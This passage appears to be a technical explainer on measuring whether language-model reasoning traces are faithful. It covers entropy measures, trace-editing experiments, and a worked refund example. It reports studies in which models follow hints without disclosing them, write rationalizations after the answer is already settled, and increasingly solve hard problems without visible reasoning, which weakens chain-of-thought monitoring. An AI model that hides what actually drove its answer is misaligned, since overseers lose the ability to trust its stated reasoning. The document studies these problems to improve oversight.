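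*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines faithfulness in a sense close to disclosure, but in practice it proposes testing for dependence by changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the output changes as expected. The guide also distinguishes faithfulness from validity, because a model can rely on reasoning that is wrong.

High CDE is evidence against coherence. If a model answers yes 90% of the time after the same trace, at least 10% of its decisions don't follow from the text, because a text can support at most one of the two verdicts. But low CDE isn't evidence that the decisions do follow, because it is calculated only from the model's probabilities, without checking whether the trace supports the decision. A model that argued that a meme was harmless and then called it harmful with 99% probability would have a CDE of only 0.081 bits. Annotators for Mei and colleagues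 had to read the explanations they rated to establish that the decisions followed from them.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an extreme case, using grade-school math problems whose traces a program can check. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems correctly answered 82% of problems similar to their training data but never wrote a valid trace. If such a model is confident in its answers, its CDE is low even though the trace doesn't support them. The paper notes that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

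CDE alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning trace either. A model that answers yes to everything has a CDE of zero, whatever its traces contain. Testing for dependence involves comparing the answer distributions across traces, as mutual information does.

An entropy computed for one fixed input cannot show whether the traces disclose what influenced the answer. Every term in the split holds x constant, so a factor in x that pushes all runs towards the same answer produces no variation to measure. If the flag makes the model answer yes every time, then CDE, marginal decision entropy and mutual information are all zero, whether or not the traces mention the flag. To detect the flag's influence, a researcher has to change the input, for example by removing the flag.

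### The pasted-trace argument

The best case for a link between these entropies and faithfulness starts from how a language model reads its own text. A standard model computes the distribution of the next token from the tokens before it. It stores intermediate results to save time, but it would compute the same results from the same tokens if someone else had written them. So if a researcher pastes trace e after input x, the decision has the same distribution as when the model wrote e itself:

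p(d | x, e pasted in) = p(d | e, x)

(Every token has to match, including the markers around the trace, and so do the decoder settings. Rounding can still cause small differences.)

Two runs of a language model on the same input differ because of random draws, and the text records the outcome of every draw. So no unrecorded factor varies between runs and influences both the trace and the decision. In people, such a factor can exist. Someone's mood, for example, might shape both the reasons they give and the choice they make, so the two could vary together even if the reasons had no effect on the choice.

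Mutual information between trace and decision therefore measures the trace's effect on the decision, not just a correlation. In toy model A, for example, replacing the attack trace with the pun trace would reverse the verdict. If mutual information is high and CDE is low, the trace determines the decision.

However, the model may depend on the text without depending on the argument in it. Suppose a trace consists of reasons r followed by a stated verdict v, such as "so this is hateful". The chain rule for mutual information gives

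I(e;d|x) = I(v;d|x) + I(r;d|v,x)

If the reasoning trace r already states the verdict v and the model copies it between its answer tags, decision entropy is zero and reasoning entropy accounts for all the uncertainty. This is true whether the reasons produced the verdict or the model would have written the same verdict after any reasons. A phrase could have the same effect as a stated verdict, for example if the model answered no after every trace that contained "wait". Measuring I(r;v|x) would show whether the reasons affect the verdict only if r didn't already contain the verdict, and real traces often state it several times.

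A decision can depend on the reasoning trace even when the mutual information between them is low. If a model always copies the verdict in its trace, and all its traces for a given meme end in "yes", the mutual information is zero. Yet replacing the trace with one that ends in "no" would reverse the decision. Sampling the model's own traces can't reveal this dependence because they all end in the same verdict.

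Some services show users only a summary of the trace. If a separate program writes the summary s from the trace e alone, then s carries no more information about the decision d than e does, so H(d|s,x) is at least as large as H(d|e,x). Giving the model the summary in place of the trace wouldn't test whether the original decision depended on the trace, because the model didn't use the summary when it made that decision.

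### Four combinations of CDE and mutual information

Each cell below gives an example, with CDE first and mutual information second.

| | Low mutual information | High mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Low CDE | Every trace calls the meme an obvious slur, and the model answers yes with 99% probability (0.081 and 0 bits) | Half the traces interpret the meme as an attack and lead to yes; half interpret it as a pun and lead to no (0.081 and 0.919 bits) |
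| High CDE | Every trace describes the image without a verdict, and the model then answers at random (1 and 0 bits) | The model must choose among four attack types. Half its traces leave one pair of types open and half leave the other pair, and it then picks at random within the pair (1 and 1 bit) |

The last example needs four labels because a yes-or-no decision has at most 1 bit to divide between CDE and mutual information.

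Low CDE with near-zero mutual information is the hardest combination to interpret. It could come from a model that settles on yes before it starts reasoning and then writes a justification, or from one that reasons carefully about an easy question, because every sound trace leads to the same answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a trace that looks like the first kind. While Llama 3.1 8B answered a multiple-choice question from GPQA-Diamond, a readout from inside the network gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps. The written calculation, however, arrived at 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58 m/s, and the model remarked that its solution matched none of the options. The paper cautions that such readouts may detect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution. In another example, the probability jumped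 from 0 to 1 only when the model wrote down the answer, after it had already made the inference that produced it.

### Predicting properties of the output

Even real dependence may be of little use to a reader who wants to predict one particular property of the output. Call the property y, let d stand for the whole output, and suppose that the output and the input determine y. Anwar and colleagues split the shared information as follows:

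I(d;e|x) = I(y;e|x) + I(d;e|y,x)

Only the first term helps predict y. They prove that giving an ideal predictor the trace as well as the input can raise its accuracy by at most √(2 × I(y;e|x)), with information measured in nats. If the trace contains 0.02 nats about y, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

The split explains the earlier result that shared information is necessary but not sufficient for such a gain. Both terms are zero when the trace and output share no information, but any information they do share may all be in the second term. Suppose a model's output names one of two targeted groups and gives a verdict. The trace determines the group, and the model then picks the verdict at random. The trace shares 1 bit with the output but doesn't help a reader predict the verdict.

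### Cutting and altering traces

In intervention tests, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes, as Pan and Pan (2026) recount in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. In early experiments, answers often stayed the same after such changes.

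Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the inserted-mistake test. They took traces that had led to right answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before tampering | Tampering led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
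| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu's use of different kinds of alteration on different benchmarks doesn't explain the pattern. When they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, as they had on GSM8K, 64.5% of the runs ended in a wrong answer. Within MMLU, where the question format and the alterations were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained specifically to reason, was generally less likely to carry the mistake through to its answer.

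Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The model can still see the question, so if it reads "7" in its reasoning where the question has "3", it can use the right number without comment. It would then get the same test result as a model that never reads its reasoning. The test also lets the model write new reasoning after the altered step, so it doesn't measure how a complete pasted trace affects the decision. Jia and Mu distinguish their measure, how tightly the text constrains what follows, from full faithfulness.

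Their restriction to questions the model had originally answered correctly could also affect the rates. Pan and Pan studied this kind of filter with arithmetic problems, for which a program can compute what the answer should become after an edit. Let A be 1 if the model's answer changes as it should, and C be 1 if its original answer was right. Keeping only the right answers shifts the measured rate of A by

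Cov(A,C) / P(C = 1)

For example, suppose a model gets 80% of problems right, and responds properly to the edit on 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The true rate is 62%, but filtering to the problems it got right gives 70%. In Pan and Pan's main experiment, which ran GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, the filter raised the rate by 7.4 points. It raised the rate for all four systems they tested. The filter could lower the rate for Jia and Mu, who counted wrong answers instead of properly updated ones.

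Comparing dependence with human judgements of faithfulness gives a more awkward result. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark scores dependence by removing each of a trace's T steps in turn and averaging the change in the probability of the final answer a:

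score = (1/T) × Σᵢ |P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

The score was lower for faithful traces, though it is supposed to be higher. Its AUROC when used as intended was 0.349, well below chance. Among traces with right answers, faithful ones averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out the answer without the missing step, while a rationalization tied closely to its answer no longer supports that answer once a step is gone. Annotators can't observe a model's computation, so their labels may partly reflect how coherent a trace is. But the same reversal appeared in a separate set of traces where the labels came from experiments with hints.

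### Influences that the trace omits

Researchers can test whether a model discloses its use of a hint by adding the hint to the input and taking it away. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models rationalized biased answers without acknowledging the bias. According to Jia and Mu's summary, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

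In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong option, E, on a mathematics question when it had no hint. When given a hint pointing to the right option, B, it wrote a sound-looking derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader would find the decision coherent with this trace and could not tell the trace from an ordinary solution. The two answers could also have differed by chance, since each is a single sample.

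*Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated samples to rule out chance. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered MMLU questions 100 times with a hint, such as a professor's preference for a wrong option, and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's share by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer parts of that trace into the prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations each time.

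This design separates the hint's effect through the reasoning text from its direct effect on the answer. Suppose the hinted answer appears in 10% of runs without the hint and 60% with it. If traces written under the hint produce that answer in 50% of runs when pasted into the prompt without the hint, then 40 of the 50 points come through the text. The other 10 appear only when the hint is in the prompt. The decision would then depend heavily on a trace that doesn't mention the hint, which is the main influence on the decision. Angdembay and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that unmentioned hints can act through the trace.

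### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A model may reach its answer long before it stops reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on five mathematics and science benchmarks and had them give a trial answer after each reasoning step. Depending on the model, 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one.

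These figures are upper estimates of how much reasoning the model wrote after its answer settled, because a trial answer that matches the final one may still change later. On a yes-or-no question, a model that chose its trial answers at random would match its final answer on the first try half the time. Min and colleagues also found that answers that look settled can change. They stopped the reasoning once confidence in the trial answer exceeded 0.95. The answer at that point was wrong in 44% of cases on average, and in about 42% of those cases, the full trace reached the right answer.

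Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles for good. They forced an answer after every sentence and marked the sentence that raised confidence the most. This boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, and confidence stayed high afterwards. On AIME 2025 problems, they then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 and checked whether the final answer survived:

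| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% of answers survived | 95% survived |
| 50% | 27% survived | 72% survived |

The earlier text clearly matters more. The comparison isn't quite even, because traces with altered later numbers kept the first part intact, while traces with altered earlier numbers ended at the boundary. Altering half the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, although Scalena and colleagues call this text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little to no effect on the answer. They excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the results apply to cases where the trace was useful.

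Text that doesn't change the answer can still have a purpose. For example, if a model checks its work and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, but the check might have changed it if there had been a mistake.

Models seem to settle on an answer earlier when the question is easier. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, with a separate model that read only the text so far. On MMLU, the probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer well before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the text-only model improved at nearly the same rate. The paper measured the difference as 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

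*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can abstain from acting and found that probes could predict the decision well only at the end of the reasoning. Three-quarters of the way through, their AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a text-only baseline (0.631). At the end, it was 0.976. Some of that increase may come from the trace stating the decision, since activations at the end can contain information copied from the text.

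An answer may be readable from a model's activations before the model has committed to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read the carries in an arithmetic problem from activations at the prompt. But when the researchers asked the model for the answer directly at successive points in the trace, its answer usually became stably correct only near the end.

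### Restated answers

The masking experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* showed how a stated answer can raise a model's confidence. Papamichalis and Ruane tested the effect on accuracy, which led to the earlier estimate that copying accounts for a quarter to a half of what models achieve with traces fed back to them. They had models write traces, deleted the boxed final answer, and gave the traces back with a request for the answer. They then repeated the test after removing every restatement of the correct answer and the last sentence of the trace.

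| Model | Accuracy with restatements | Accuracy without them | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B on GSM8K | 75.5% | 41.2% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B on MATH-500 | 34.2% | 19.9% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 68.8% | 49.5% | 28% |

The true share due to copying could be smaller, because deleting the last sentence can remove a real reasoning step, or larger, because the procedure misses paraphrased answers. All the models were small. The procedure also removed only correct answers, whereas a test of faithfulness would have to remove the model's own answer even when it is wrong.

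Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave traces from stronger models to weaker ones. When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately from part of a trace, 94.5% of their first right answers came after the trace had stated the answer, counting only cases where the stronger model was also right. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of their first right answers came before the trace had stated the answer. So the unfinished reasoning was useful, but the models had to build on it.

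On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace had stated the answer. Many of those questions test knowledge that the weaker models may already have had.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

It is becoming less safe to infer from these results that a model probably needs a trace to answer a hard question. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and others, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

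Jia and Mu measured difficulty relative to the model's own accuracy, so a question on which Gemma-2-9B followed a corrupted step may be one that a frontier model can answer without a trace. The frontier model may still rely on a trace when it writes one, but researchers need to measure its answer without a trace before they credit the trace with the result.

Training can also strengthen the connection between trace and output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to write traces that share more information with their outputs. In two settings, the outputs then depended more on the traces and agreed with them more often, but the measured dependence did not increase on safety benchmarks.

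### A worked test

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days, and a model has to decide whether to refund an item that a customer bought on 12 February 2026 and returned on 9 March. In its traces, the model counts 25 days, compares this with the limit and concludes that the refund is allowed. It then answers yes almost every time. It may have settled on yes from the question alone, copied the verdict stated in the trace, or followed the argument.

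A researcher first measures the no-trace decision entropy, CDE and marginal decision entropy, and notes which answer the model prefers without a trace. The remaining tests paste in edited traces and require a decision immediately afterwards, so that the model can't write new reasoning:

- Strip every statement of the verdict from the trace.
- Swap in a complete trace from a similar case in which the customer was too late.
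- Strip the verdict and change the key step, so that the count is 35 days instead of 25.
- Strip the verdict and reword the count without changing it. This is a placebo edit, which Pan and Pan also include in their tests.

The three explanations predict:

| Measurement | Settled from the question | Copies the stated verdict | Follows the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-trace entropy | Low, favouring yes | Low or high | Low or high |
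| CDE | Low | Low | Low |
| Marginal decision entropy | Low | Low | Low |
| Verdict stripped | Yes | Same as without a trace | Yes |
| Late-return trace swapped in | Yes | No | No |
| Count changed to 35 days | Yes | Same as without a trace | No |
| Count reworded | Yes | Same as without a trace | Yes |

CDE and marginal decision entropy can't distinguish between the three explanations. Stripping the verdict from the trace can't either if the model already answers yes confidently without a trace, because the model would answer yes under all three. Swapping the trace can still show whether the model responds to the text, and changing the count can show whether it responds to the argument.

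Suppose the probability of yes is 0.70 without a reasoning trace and 0.99 after every trace the model writes. The no-trace entropy is 0.881 bits, CDE and marginal decision entropy are both 0.081 bits, and mutual information is zero. Suppose also that, after the edited traces, the probability of yes is 0.96 with the verdict stripped, 0.05 with the late-return trace, 0.12 with the changed count and 0.95 with the reworded count.

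Changing the count lowered the probability of yes by 0.83 compared with rewording it, so the decision depends strongly on that step even though mutual information is zero. The probability would have returned to 0.70 without the verdict if the model only copied verdicts, and a model that had already decided from the question would have kept its answer when given the late-return trace.

If the model had kept answering yes after the count changed to 35, it would have been unclear whether it had ignored the trace or had checked the dates and corrected the count. Removing the dates from the question would prevent the correction but also make the input less like the ones the model normally receives.

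The researcher should repeat the test on many refund cases, including those the model originally got wrong, to avoid the selection effect that Pan and Pan measured. Refunds suit the test because a program can compute the right verdict after every edit. With hateful memes, people would have to judge what each altered step implies, and they might disagree.
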